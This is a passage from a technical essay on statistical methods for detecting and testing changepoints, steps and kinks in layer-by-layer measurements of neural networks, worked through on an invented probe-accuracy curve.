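| 4 | 4.11 | Settles at 4.11 |
| 5 | 2.90, 4.21, 4.11 | Settles at 4.11 |
| 6 | −0.88 | Leaves the network |
| 7 | 36.0 | Leaves the network |
| 8 | 12.8 | Leaves the network |
| 9 | 10.88, 9.57, 10.88, … | Alternates forever |
| 10 | 9.57, 10.88, 9.57, … | Alternates forever |

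The full curve has two kinks, but the model allows only one. Its squared error is lowest, at 126.1, for a kink at layer 3.76. The error has a second dip, almost as deep, at layer 4.11 and a third at layer 10, where it is 197.1. The alternating runs jump back and forth across the third dip. When a run starts in the middle of the rise, the two fitted lines have similar slopes and cross far away, which explains the absurd estimate of layer 36. Even the best single kink comes more than a layer before the rise begins, because the plateau at the end makes the second line too shallow.

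Muggeo warns that the method may not find the best fit overall, and shows an example in which the error alternates between two values for 30 iterations. He suggests shortening each move, stopping at the iteration with the best value, and running the method from several starting positions. He also suggests checking the gap at the end, because a model with joined lines is questionable if the gap is still large.

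A layerwise curve is so short that the analyst can fit a kink without starting values. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the analyst fits one line to the layers on the left and another to those on the right. If the lines cross between the two layers, the crossing is a candidate for the kink. Every layer is also a candidate, with the lines forced to meet there. The best-fitting kink must be one of these candidates, and 12 layers give only about twenty. Muggeo's objection that a grid search becomes cumbersome with several changepoints or a lot of data hardly applies to such short curves. His other objection, that the standard errors of the slopes may be too small if the analyst finds the best position and then treats it as known, still applies.

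Knowing something about the curve's shape makes the estimate more precise. Muggeo fitted a kink to the share of babies born with Down syndrome at different ages of the mother. With both slopes free, he estimated the kink at 31.1 years, with a standard error of 0.72. Requiring the line before the kink to be flat moved the estimate to 31.5 and reduced the standard error to 0.55. He credits Hinkley with first observing this gain, in 1971. The same restriction is often reasonable for a probe curve, since a probe's accuracy should stay at the guessing rate until the layer where the information becomes available. But if accuracy is already rising slowly before the kink, the restriction will bias the estimate.

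### Several changepoints

Lad and colleagues' four stages of inference would need three boundaries, which an analyst could search for in the same way, by trying every combination. But adding changepoints never makes the fit worse. With eleven steps in a 12-layer curve, every layer has its own level and the squared error is zero. The analyst therefore needs a rule for choosing the number of changepoints.

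The usual rule is a penalty. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, choose the number $m$ of changepoints and their positions to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment } i) + \beta m$$

where $C$ measures how badly the model fits a segment and $\beta$ is the price of one more changepoint. For steps with normal errors of known standard deviation $\sigma$, the cost of a segment is its squared error divided by $\sigma^2$, apart from a constant. Two common prices come from general criteria for choosing between models. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) sets $\beta = 2p$ and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets $\beta = p \log n$, where $n$ is the number of points and $p$ is the number of parameters that each changepoint adds. A step adds a level and a position, so $p$ is 2 if the position counts as a parameter.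 For 12 layers the prices are then 4.0 and about 5.0.

On the invented curve, the price determines the result as follows, with the penalty in the units of the squared error ($\beta\sigma^2$):

| Penalty for each changepoint | Steps after layers | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1875 | None | 2117 |
| 169 to 1875 | 6 | 242 |
| 43 to 169 | 6 and 8 | 73 |
| 25 to 43 | 5, 6 and 8 | 30 |
| 2.1 to 25 | 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 5.6 |

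If the values have a standard error of 1 percentage point, AIC and BIC both select four boundaries, after layers 5, 6, 7 and 8. The penalty limits the number of steps, but a step model is still wrong for a gradual rise, so the fit approximates the rise with several steps. If the standard error is 3.2 points, as it would be with about 200 prompts, AIC selects three boundaries and BIC two. Depending on the standard error and the criterion, a paper could report two, three or four transitions from the same twelve values.

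Showing the whole range of penalties, as in the table, helps. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) covers how to search over penalties quickly. Several boundaries at adjacent layers are a sign that the curve slopes where the model has steps.

Killick and colleagues' own contribution is an algorithm called PELT, for Pruned Exact Linear Time. It builds on an earlier method that works from left to right. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest penalised cost for the first $s$ points. The last changepoint before $s$ must come after some point $t$, so

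$$F(s) = \min_{t < s}\left\{F(t) + C(y_{t+1}, \dots, y_s) + \beta\right\}$$

with $F(0) = -\beta$. The algorithm calculates $F(1)$, then $F(2)$, and so on, reusing the earlier results. PELT adds a pruning rule. Suppose that, for some $t$,

$$F(t) + C(y_{t+1}, \dots, y_s) \ge F(s)$$

Then $t$ can never be the best last changepoint for any longer stretch of data, so the algorithm drops it. (For some cost functions the left side needs an extra constant.)

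For the invented curve with $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the best description of the first five layers is a single level, which gives $F(5) = 2.8$. Adding a step after layer 5 gives $F(6) = 2.8 + 0 + 5 = 7.8$. Keeping all six layers at one level has a squared error of 46, so the left side of the rule for $t = 0$ is $-5 + 46 = 41$. Because this is more than 7.8, PELT no longer tests a single level running from layer 1 past layer 6.

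Pruning saves time without changing the answer, which matters for the long series that Killick and colleagues had in mind, such as genomes and financial records. The main alternative, binary segmentation, finds the best single changepoint, splits the data there and repeats the search on each part. It is fast but can miss the best overall solution. On several years of hourly wave heights from the North Atlantic, PELT found 17 changes in variability, while binary segmentation found 6, none of them between 2008 and 2012. Layerwise curves are much shorter. A 12-layer curve has only 78 possible segments, which a computer can evaluate instantly, and even an 80-layer network has just 79,079 ways to place three steps. PELT is useful for these curves because it gives an exact solution and the software already exists.

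### Why the standard penalties are doubtful for short curves

Killick and colleagues' main simulations used series of 100 to 50,000 points, with at least 30 points between changes. They counted a changepoint as correct if the estimate was within 10 points of the true position. By that standard, every possible estimate of a boundary in the middle of a 12-layer network would count as correct. Their results are good evidence about long series but are of little relevance to curves with 12 to 80 points.

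The penalties also rely on approximations for large $n$. In deriving BIC for smooth models, Grønneberg and colleagues point out that the usual formula drops several small terms. Keeping one of them would replace $\log n$ with $\log(n/2\pi)$, which lowers the penalty per parameter from 10.8 to 9.0 at 50,000 points, from 4.4 to 2.5 at 80 points, and from 2.5 to 0.65 at 12 points. The change hardly matters at 50,000 points, but at 12 it removes about three quarters of the penalty, so the formula gives little basis for choosing between fits at 12 layers. The smaller penalty is not necessarily right either, since the other dropped terms depend on the analyst's prior beliefs.

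The usual derivations of AIC and BIC don't apply to step models, because they assume that the fit changes smoothly with the parameters, and the fit of a step model jumps whenever the changepoint passes a data point. Grønneberg and colleagues therefore derive different formulas for jump models. These also rely on large-sample approximations, so the doubt about short curves remains.

When the noise level $\sigma$ is unknown, software often estimates it from the fit itself, and the cost becomes $n \log(S/n)$, where $S$ is the squared error. If every layer has its own level, $S$ is zero and the cost is minus infinity, so the fit with eleven steps is chosen under any finite penalty. The analyst has to limit the number of changepoints or get the noise level from elsewhere, most obviously from differences between prompts, although these don't include the network's own irregularities from layer to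 layer. For a short curve, it seems safer to calibrate the penalty on simulated curves with the same number of layers and similar errors than to take it from a formula.

### Why theory locates a jump better than a kink

Statisticians describe precision by how fast the error shrinks as a series gains points. *Jump or Kink* (Yining Chen, 2021) compares these rates for a single changepoint. The error is a fraction of the series length, so 0.01 means half a layer in a 50-layer network.

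Suppose the analyst misplaces the changepoint by a small fraction $\Delta$ of a series with $n$ points. If the curve jumps, the model is wrong by the full size of the jump at about $n\Delta$ points, so the squared error grows in proportion to $n\Delta$. The analyst can detect the mistake once this growth is distinguishable from the noise, which happens when $\Delta$ is around $1/n$.

If the fitted lines must meet at the kink, moving the changepoint by $\Delta$ shifts the fitted curve by an amount proportional to $\Delta$ over a large part of the series. The squared error therefore grows in proportion to $n\Delta^2$, and the typical error in the changepoint's position is around $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the lines don't have to meet, a misplaced changepoint affects only the points between the true and estimated positions, by up to about $\Delta$ each. The squared error then grows in proportion to $n\Delta^3$,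 which makes the misplacement much harder to detect.

| What changes | How the analyst fits it | Typical error | Reduction with 100 times as many points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Jump allowed | $1/n$ | 100 times |
| Slope only | Lines forced to meet | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 10 times |
| Slope only | Lines free to jump | $1/n^{1/3}$ | 4.6 times |

Forcing the lines to meet therefore improves the estimate of a kink, provided the curve has no jump. Chen's procedure first fits lines that are free to jump, then refits with joined lines if the estimated jump is below $n^{-1/6}$. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 points, this located a kink better than the free fit, especially on the longer series. However, the theory holds equally well if the threshold is multiplied by any positive constant, so it does not determine which threshold to use for a 12-layer curve.

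The rates for kinks also depend on older work by Feder. In *On Asymptotic Distribution Theory in Segmented Regression Problems* (Feder, 1975), he noted that the squared error of a broken line has many corners when plotted against the position of the break, so standard least-squares theory doesn't apply directly. The dip at layer 10 in the invented curve is at such a corner. Feder transformed the problem into one smooth enough for the standard theory and showed that the results also apply to the original problem. These results hold only if the break exists. In a companion paper, *The Log Likelihood Ratio in Segmented Regression* (Feder, 1975), he showed by example that if the curve has fewer segments than the model, the estimates are no longer approximately normal, even in large samples.

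### More prompts at the same layers

These rates describe how error shrinks as a series gains points, but a network's depth is fixed. More depth would also help less than the rates suggest, because the $1/n$ rate for locating a jump gives the error as a fraction of the series length. Doubling the number of layers halves that fraction, so the error measured in layers stays about the same.

Adding prompts quickly improves the estimate of a step's position if the curve has a real step. Suppose accuracy jumps up by 3 points, the two levels are known, and errors at different layers are independent. The first layer after the jump looks closer to the lower level if its measured accuracy is more than 1.5 points too low. With accuracy near 70%, the chance of this is about 32% with 200 prompts, 7% with 2,000 and two in a million with 20,000. The estimate of a kink's position improves more gradually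 because the kink can lie anywhere between layers. A hundred times as many prompts make its error about ten times smaller.

Bai (2010) proved a more general result for steps in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*. A panel is a set of series that cover the same times, such as the yearly growth of many countries. For a network, each prompt is a series and each layer is a time. Bai assumes that every series that changes does so at the same point $k_0$, but the levels can differ between series, and so can the size and direction of the change. The estimate is the $k$ that minimises the total squared error

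$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(k)$$

where $S_i(k)$ is the squared error of a step after point $k$ in series $i$. As the number of series $N$ grows, the probability that the estimate equals $k_0$ exactly approaches 1, even if the length of the series stays fixed. In a single series this never happens, however long it is. Not every series has to change, as long as the sum of the squared changes grows faster than $\sqrt{N}$.

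The result holds even if only one point follows the change, so in principle the method can find a boundary just before a network's last layer. In Bai's simulations, each series had 10 points, roughly the depth of a small language model. The changes were random, between −2 and 2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. The estimate was poor with one series and correct every time with 100.

The average change in that simulation is zero, so averaging the 100 series before fitting a step would have removed almost all of the change. Something similar could happen in a network if a measurement rises at one layer for some prompts and falls there for others. Summing the squared errors from each prompt preserves the boundary. Bai advises against estimating a changepoint for each series and averaging the results, because the estimate for a series with no change can fall at any position. For measurements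 with a separate value for each prompt, such as patching recovery, the summed search needs no extra model runs.

Networks may violate several of Bai's assumptions. If prompts switch at different layers, Bai suggests reading the common estimate as the mean of the individual changepoints, but few prompts may switch at that layer. The proof also treats the series as independent, although all prompts pass through the same network. Bai allows weak dependence between series. For stronger dependence in short panels, Westerlund (2019), in *Common breaks in means for cross-correlated fixed-T panel data*, removes the fluctuations that the series share, then applies an existing estimator. In a network, the researcher may want to study some of those shared fluctuations, so removing them is not clearly an improvement.

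The residual stream is a bigger problem. Bai assumes that errors fluctuate around a fixed level and that their correlation fades with distance. But each layer adds to the last, so a prompt's deviations may accumulate with depth. Suppose that in a 12-layer network the true step comes after layer 3, and each layer adds a random deviation whose standard deviation equals the size of the step. In units of the deviation's variance, the expected squared error per prompt is 14.7 for a step after layer 3 and 13.2 for a step after layer 6. With enough prompts, the summed search will place the step after layer 6 almost every time, because splitting a drifting curve in the middle reduces its squared error the most. Averaging the curves first would cancel the drift, but it would also cancel steps in opposite directions. It makes sense to run both versions and investigate any disagreement.

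Adding prompts also doesn't settle how many boundaries a curve has. Bai's preliminary analysis found that when the length of the series is fixed and the number of series grows, AIC selects the correct number of breaks but BIC does not. This is contrary to the conventional view that BIC is the consistent criterion, and Bai presents it as a question for further work. The result is another reason not to rely on BIC by default when the number of layers is fixed.

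Adding prompts doesn't correct a model with the wrong shape either. Suppose the true curve is flat to layer 5, rises in a straight line to layer 9 and is flat again, as in the best fit to the invented example. With independent errors and about 2,100 prompts, enough for a standard error of 1 point, a step after layer 7 would fit better than a step after layer 6 in about four studies out of ten. Reducing that to one in twenty would take roughly 130,000 prompts. With unlimited prompts, the search would always place the step after layer 6, although the curve rises by the same amount at each of layers 6, 7, 8 and 9.

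## Testing whether there is a changepoint at all

The analyst needs a test to judge whether a step or kink improves the fit by more than chance would. The null hypothesis describes the curve without a changepoint. The p-value is the probability, under this hypothesis, of an improvement at least as large as the one observed.

### Why the ordinary F test fails

Let $S_0$ be the squared error of a constant and $S_1$ the squared error of a step. The F statistic for a curve with $L$ layers is

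$$F = \frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_1/(L-2)}$$

If the curve is flat and its errors are independent and normal with equal spread, $F$ is typically around 1 and exceeds 4.96 in 5% of 12-layer curves. $F$ is about 77 for the invented accuracy curve, which is flat to layer 5, rises to layer 9 and is then flat again.

The limit of 4.96 applies only if the analyst chose the position of the step before seeing the curve. The search tries eleven positions and keeps the one with the largest $F$. Eleven independent tests would produce at least one false alarm on 43% of flat curves. The eleven positions share the same data, so the actual rate is lower, but still above 20%.

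A second difficulty is that under the null hypothesis there is no changepoint, so the position being estimated does not exist. The statistician Robert Davies formulated this problem explicitly, as *The Greedy Bump Bias* (2026) recounts, and published papers on it in 1977 and 1987. Ordinary large-sample theory assumes that each estimate approaches a true value as the amount of data grows. On a flat curve, every position fits equally well apart from noise, so the estimated position does not converge on any one value, and $F$ does not follow its usual distribution.

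Physicists searching for a particle of unknown mass have the same problem, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. Gross and Vitells (2010) point out in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* that the mass is a parameter only if the particle exists.

### Correcting for the search

The supremum F test compares the largest $F$ with the distribution of the largest $F$. In her MIT lecture notes, Mikusheva writes that the statistic had long been known and attractive, but nobody knew its large-sample distribution until Andrews derived it in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993). The analyst leaves out candidate changepoints near the ends of the series, commonly 15% of the series at each end. In a 48-layer network, that would exclude about seven layers at each end, including many of the last layers, where several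 interpretability studies place a boundary.

The critical values come from simulation, and the original table contained an error. Andrews (2003) reported in a corrigendum that, with 15% trimming and eight changing parameters, tests using the original values rejected a true null hypothesis 8.4% of the time instead of 5%.

With so few layers, we can also use a cruder correction, multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of positions. For the invented curve, which has eleven positions, the result is still below 0.0001. This correction is valid however strongly the tests depend on each other, provided each p-value is valid.

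A kink can lie anywhere between layers, so there is no fixed number of positions to multiply by. Davies's bound covers this case. Let $t(\psi)$ be the ordinary test statistic for a change of slope at position $\psi$. If its largest absolute value exceeds $c$, then either it was already above $c$ at the first position, or it rose through $c$ somewhere along the way. Therefore

$$P\left(\max_\psi |t(\psi)| > c\right) \le P(|t| > c) + E[\text{number of upward crossings of } c]$$

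The first term is the p-value for a position fixed in advance, and the second corrects for searching over positions. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended the result to linear models with unknown error variance, which is the appropriate version for a short curve.

On the invented curve, adding the best single kink to a straight line reduces the squared error from 211.5 to 126.1. If the analyst had chosen the kink's position in advance, the p-value would be about 0.036. For independent errors and a search from layer 2 to layer 11, the expected number of crossings is about 0.14, so the corrected p-value is at most about 0.17 and the kink is no longer significant.

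Muggeo's *segmented* package includes this kind of test. According to its manual page, *Testing for a change in the slope* in the R Documentation, the test evaluates the statistic at ten equally spaced positions by default, from the second value to the second-last. In a 12-layer network, these are layers 2 to 11. According to the same page, the p-value is an upper bound, so the test is slightly conservative, and the best of the ten positions is not an estimate of the changepoint.

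If the expected number of crossings is hard to calculate, you can estimate it by simulation. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes Gross and Vitells's recipe: simulate about 100 datasets without a signal, count how often the squared statistic crosses a low level such as 0.5, and scale the average to the level of interest with a known formula. Suppose the average is 4 crossings and the observed squared statistic is 9, or three standard errors. The expected number of crossings at 9 is $4e^{-(9-0.5)/2}$, or about 0.057. The p-value rises from 0.0027 to about 0.06, a factor of 22. This factor grows with the significance of the result, so no single multiplier is right for every study. The shortcut matters most in physics, where p-values can be so small that direct simulation takes a lot of computation. It is less necessary for a curve of 12 to 80 layers, which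 can be refitted thousands of times with little computation.

Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, simulates the whole test. For $n$ observations, his statistic is

$$T = \frac{n(\tilde\sigma^2 - \hat\sigma^2)}{\hat\sigma^2}$$

where $\tilde\sigma^2$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean squared errors of the straight line and the best kink. The p-value comes from four steps:

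1. Fit a straight line and keep the residuals, the distances between the data and the line.
2. Multiply each residual by its own random draw from a standard normal distribution. The result is an artificial dataset with no kink.
3. Fit the line and the kink to the artificial data, searching over all positions again, and calculate $T$.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial values of $T$ that are at least as large as the real one.

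Hansen applied the test to the claim that economic growth slows once government debt passes a certain share of the economy. In 218 years of US data, the best-fitting kink was at a debt of 43.8% of GDP, with $T = 5.66$. The p-value would have been roughly 0.017 if he had known the position in advance, but the simulated p-value was 0.15. He calls the result inconclusive rather than negative, because in his simulations the test detected a slope change of the estimated size only about 70% of the time.

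Two papers offer alternatives to taking the maximum. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, derive tests that have the best average power over the possible alternative hypotheses in large samples. Muggeo (2016), in *Testing with a nuisance parameter present only under the alternative*, avoids estimating the position and obtains p-values from the normal or t distribution. In his simulations, this test was more powerful than earlier ones.

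### The null hypothesis decides the answer

None of these corrections helps if the null hypothesis is implausible. Twelve points on a perfectly straight line with any nonzero slope give an $F$ of about 31 for a step against a constant. The p-value is below 0.005 even after multiplying it by eleven, the number of possible split positions. The test is right to reject a constant, but the line has no step. Most layerwise curves rise or fall with depth, so a test against a constant will nearly always be significant, and that result provides very little evidence of a boundary.

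Using a straight line instead of a constant as the null model leaves a similar problem. A significant result shows that the curve is not straight, but the curve may bend smoothly rather than at a kink. For example, twelve points on a parabola give an $F$ of at least 150 for a kink against a line, although a parabola has a constant second derivative and therefore no kink.

A non-significant result can also be misleading. Testing a kink against a line on the invented curve gave p-values as high as 0.17, even though the curve is far from straight. The test had little power because a single kink also describes the curve poorly.

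The null hypothesis should therefore be the most plausible smooth curve without a boundary, such as a straight line, a low-order polynomial or a sigmoid, depending on the measurement. The curve must be flexible enough to follow ordinary curvature, but not so flexible that it absorbs a real step. For example, a polynomial of degree 11 can pass through any 12 points. If several smooth curves are plausible, the researcher can test the changepoint model against each one and claim a changepoint only if every test rejects the smooth curve. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because a false claim would require rejecting every curve, including the true one.

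Distinguishing a kink from a jump requires another test. Hansen assumes that the two lines meet, and wrote that he knew of no way to test this assumption. A later working paper, *Robust Inference and Testing of Continuity in Threshold Regression Models* (2017), proposes two tests.

### Assumptions that layers break

Andrews's critical values and Hansen's p-values both rely on long series. In Hansen's simulations with 218 observations, his test rejected a true null 10.6% of the time at a nominal 10%, but that result gives little assurance that the test would be as accurate with only 12 layers.

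Dependence between layers is a greater problem. Suppose a 48-layer curve is flat, and the correlation between errors is 0.9 for adjacent layers, 0.81 for layers two apart, and so on. The analyst tests for a step in the middle, chosen in advance, so there is no search to correct for. The numerator and denominator of $F$ would have the same expected value if the errors were independent, but here the expected numerator is about 17 times the expected denominator. Correlated errors push the averages of the two halves apart. They also reduce the variation within each half, so the test underestimates the noise.

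Hansen's simulation doesn't correct this. Step 2 multiplies each residual by an independent random number, which removes any correlation between neighbouring layers from the artificial data. He requires the terms in his model to be uncorrelated from one observation to the next, and included the previous year's growth as a predictor partly to achieve this.

The errors also differ in size. The sampling variance of an accuracy is largest at 50% and nearly 13 times smaller at 98%, so a probe curve becomes less noisy as it rises with depth. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's critical values perform poorly when variances are unequal or when the explanatory variables change slowly, and they recommend simulated critical values. Layer number, which increases by one at each layer, is an extreme case of a slowly changing variable.

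### A test that uses the prompts

In econometrics, the closest match to a layerwise study is probably *Panel kink regression with an unknown threshold* (2017). It extends Hansen's model to many units observed over a fixed number of periods and uses a bootstrap to test for a kink. If prompts are the units and layers are the periods, we can estimate how errors at different layers vary together from the data across prompts.

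Let $y_i$ be the list of $L$ measurements for prompt $i$, and $\bar y$ the average over $N$ prompts. For a probe, each measurement is 1 if the probe was right and 0 if it was wrong. The estimated covariance matrix of the average curve is

$$V = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \bar y)(y_i - \bar y)^{\top}$$

Its diagonal holds the squared standard error at each layer, and the other entries hold the covariances between layers. Generalised least squares then fits a shape $m$ by minimising

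$$Q(m) = (\bar y - m)^{\top} V^{-1} (\bar y - m)$$

With independent errors of equal size, $Q$ is the squared error divided by the squared standard error. With correlated errors, a misfit that neighbouring layers share adds little to $Q$, while a jump between them adds much more. The best-fitting curve may therefore run slightly above or below most of the points, which looks wrong on a plot but isn't necessarily a mistake.

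The minimum of $Q$ also measures goodness of fit. If the shape is right and there are many prompts, this minimum approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $L - p$ degrees of freedom, where $p$ is the number of fitted parameters. A value far above $L - p$ means the shape misses the curve by more than sampling error would explain. The approximation is less reliable for a step, because $Q$ does not vary smoothly with the step's position.

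To test for a changepoint, the researcher can simulate complete studies in which the smooth null is true:

1. Fit the smooth null and the changepoint model to the real curve, and record $D$, the difference between their minimum values of $Q$.
2. Draw $N$ prompts with replacement. For each, take its deviation from the average curve, $y_i - \bar y$, at all layers together, and add it to the fitted smooth null.
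3. From these artificial prompts, calculate a new average and a new covariance matrix. Refit both models, including the full search for the position, and record the new $D$.
4. Repeat $B$ times. The p-value is one plus the number of artificial values at least as large as the real $D$, divided by $B + 1$.

Each deviation keeps its values at all layers together, so the artificial curves have roughly the same correlations and unequal variances as the real ones. Repeating the search in step 3 corrects for having chosen the changepoint's position by searching.

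Estimating the covariance again each time also matters because the inverse of an estimated matrix tends to be too large. With 200 prompts and 48 layers, this makes $Q$ for a straight line about 30% larger on average than the chi-square distribution predicts, even if the line is correct. With fewer prompts than layers, $V$ has no inverse, so the researcher has to simplify it, for example by assuming that correlation falls steadily with distance between layers.

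The covariance matrix $V$ treats the trained probes as fixed, so it covers only the variation from choosing other test prompts. If an unlucky training set lowers accuracy over a run of layers, the test will treat the dip as real. To account for variation from probe training, the researcher can retrain the probes several times on freshly drawn examples, calculate the covariance between layers across these repetitions, and add it to $V$. Each artificial study in step 2 then also needs a random deviation for probe training, shared by all its prompts.

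### With enough prompts, every simple shape fails

The minimum value of $Q$ for the wrong shape grows in proportion to the number of prompts. The table below assumes that errors are independent and that adding prompts doesn't change the invented curve. The last column is the root-mean-square distance between the shape and the curve, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Shape | $Q$, 200 prompts | $Q$, 2,100 prompts | $Q$, 20,000 prompts | Reject at 5% above | Typical misfit |
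|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 202 | 2,117 | 20,162 | 19.7 | 13.3 |
| Straight line | 20.1 | 212 | 2,014 | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| One step | 23.0 | 242 | 2,305 | 16.9 | 4.5 |
| One kink | 12.0 | 126 | 1,201 | 15.5 | 3.2 |
| Flat, rise, flat | 0.5 | 5.7 | 54 | 15.5 | 0.7 |

With 200 prompts, the data don't rule out a single kink, even though it misses the curve by about 3 points. With 20,000, they rule out every shape in the table, including one that comes within 0.7 points of a curve that rises by 32. Real networks are irregular, so a study with a million tokens will probably reject any shape with a handful of parameters. The simulated test has the same weakness, because with enough prompts, a step that happens to capture some small irregularity will significantly improve on the smooth null.

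Reporting how well each shape approximates the curve is therefore more useful for large studies. The typical misfit expresses this in the units of the measurement, and it doesn't keep growing as prompts are added. With few prompts, part of the misfit is sampling error, which the researcher can estimate from $V$ and subtract. In the example, the typical misfit is slightly larger for a step than for a straight line, however small the step's p-value against a constant.

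Hansen's theory for the kink's position fits this approach because it treats the kink only as the best approximation to the data, much like the "least false" changepoint of a step model.

The researcher could instead treat the network's irregularities as noise and add a variance $\omega^2$ to each diagonal entry of $V$. The test then measures a change against the usual unevenness between layers, and using more prompts no longer guarantees rejection. But the result depends largely on the choice of $\omega$. If the researcher estimates $\omega$ from how poorly the smooth null fits the same curve, a real step will inflate the estimate and be harder to detect.

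### Testing a layer after choosing it

Researchers may prefer to find a boundary first and then test whether it is real. An ordinary z-test comparing the layers on either side is invalid here, because the boundary was chosen for its large difference. In *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019) simulated series of 2,000 points with no change, used an algorithm to place about 50 changepoints in each, and tested them. The ordinary z-test produced too many false positives.

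Their own test compares the observed difference only with datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same changepoint. The analyst keeps the variation within each side fixed and varies the gap $\phi$ between the two averages. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of gaps for which the search still returns the same changepoint, the p-value is

$$p = P\left(|\phi| \ge |\phi_{\text{observed}}| \;\middle|\; \phi \in \mathcal{S}\right)$$

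where $\phi$ is normal with mean zero. On the invented curve, the averages before and after layer 6 differ by 25 points. The search still picks layer 6 if the gap is at least 24.0 points, or if it is negative and at least 3.1 in size. With 200 prompts and independent errors, the standard deviation of the gap is about 1.9 points, so a gap of 25 is practically impossible by chance and the p-value is close to zero.

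An earlier method by Hyun and colleagues also fixed the direction of the change. Doing so here would leave only gaps above 24.0 for comparison and raise the p-value to about 0.001. Fixing more than necessary reduces power, as Jewell and colleagues also found on real data. Of the 38 changepoints they estimated in the composition of a stretch of human DNA, 15 were significant under a test close to the earlier method, and 25 to 27 were significant under their less restrictive versions.

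For layerwise curves, the method has the same limitations as the earlier tests. It assumes independent normal errors with known variance, although a good estimate of the variance can replace the true value. Jewell and colleagues say it would be quite challenging to extend the method to joined lines with a change in slope. The method also tests for a difference between two averages, which a sloping straight line has even without a changepoint.

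*TUNE* (2024) works with any detection algorithm and tests whether there is a true changepoint near each detected one. This suits interpretability, where a claim about layer 17 usually still holds if the change is at layer 18. It also controls error rates over all the detected changepoints together.

A simpler option in layerwise studies is to split the prompts into two halves. The researcher locates the boundary with one half, then reduces each prompt in the other half to a single number, such as its average over the layers after the boundary minus its average over the layers before. An ordinary t-test on those numbers is valid if the prompts are independent, however strongly the layers are correlated. Jewell and colleagues instead tried splitting a series into odd and even points, using one half to find changepoints and the other to test them, but lost power because the search had only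 half the points. Splitting prompts keeps every layer in both halves.

The single number can also target a step more directly. If the boundary comes after layer $k$, one choice is

$$(y_{k+1} - y_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_k - y_{k-1}) + (y_{k+2} - y_{k+1})\right]$$

which is the jump at the boundary minus the average of the jumps just before and after it. On a straight line it is zero. On the invented curve, the jump after layer 6 is 8 points and its neighbours are both 7, so the excess is 1 point, compared with a difference of 25 between the two averages.

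### Trying many metrics and tasks

A study may test probe accuracy, logit-lens rank and patching recovery on several tasks and models. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real changepoints, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, to 0.0025 here, keeps the overall error rate below 5%. This requires enough simulations to produce p-values that small. With 199 artificial studies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so no result could pass.

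Dividing the significance threshold by the number of metrics is stricter than necessary when the metrics rise and fall together, as they may when they come from the same prompts. In each artificial study, the researcher can instead draw one set of artificial prompts for all the metrics, put the improvements on a common scale, and record the largest. A metric's real improvement is significant if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima. This accounts for both the correlation between metrics and the search over layers within each one.

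Either correction has to include every metric, task and threshold the researcher tried, even those not reported in the paper. If nobody kept a record, the researcher can still use the existing prompts to choose one metric and one boundary, then test that choice once on new prompts.

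## Telling an abrupt change from a smooth one

A test can show that a curve changes without showing how quickly it changes. "Sharp" and "gradual" describe the number of layers over which the change takes place. Researchers can estimate this number and give an uncertainty interval for it.

### The width of a logistic curve

Statisticians also call the sigmoid a four-parameter logistic because it has four parameters to estimate: a lower level $a$, a range $\delta$, a midpoint $\tau$ and a slope $\kappa = 1/s$. The transition width is about $4.39/\kappa$ layers.

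For the invented accuracy curve, the best fit has its midpoint near layer 7 and a slope of about 1.2 per layer, so the transition is about 3.7 layers wide.

To get a 95% interval for the width, the analyst fixes the width at each of many values, refits the other three parameters, and records the squared error divided by the squared standard error. The interval includes every width whose result is within 3.84 of the smallest result, where 3.84 is the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. If errors at different layers are independent, the interval runs from about 3.0 to 4.3 layers with 2,100 prompts, and from roughly 2 to 7 layers with 200.

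Neither interval reaches zero, so both studies rule out a step. But in the smaller study, accuracy could climb over anywhere from two layers to more than half of the network. Describing the transition only as "gradual" would leave out this uncertainty. Whether a width counts as sharp also depends on the network's depth, since 3.7 layers is 31% of a 12-layer model and 8% of a 48-layer one.

### The narrowest transition that layers can show

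Very steep slopes all look the same. Suppose the midpoint lies halfway between two layers. The nearest measurements are half a layer away, and their distance from a perfect step, as a share of the curve's range, is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\kappa/2}}$$

At a slope of 10 per layer, the curve's distance from a true step is 0.7% of its total rise. For a curve that rises by 30 points of accuracy, that is 0.2 points, while the standard error with 200 prompts is about 3 points. At a slope of 20, the distance is 0.005%. No realistic number of prompts could distinguish a slope of 20 from a slope of 300, or either from a true step.

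If the midpoint falls exactly on a layer, that layer sits at half height whatever the slope, and a slope of 5 or more puts its neighbours within 0.7% of the two plateaus. If the single intermediate value is at some other height, different combinations of midpoint and slope can fit it. For instance, a value at 73% of the range fits a slope of 10 with the midpoint 0.1 layers before that layer, and equally well a slope of 20 with the midpoint 0.05 layers before it.

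For a curve like this, the analyst can only give an upper limit on the width of the change, such as "narrower than one layer". The slope has no upper limit, so its fitted value, and any average that includes it, depends on where the software stops.

### A kink with a rounded corner

Kinks can be more or less abrupt as well. Chiu, Lockhart and Routledge (2006), in *Bent-Cable Regression Theory and Applications*, replace the corner between two straight lines with a curved section:

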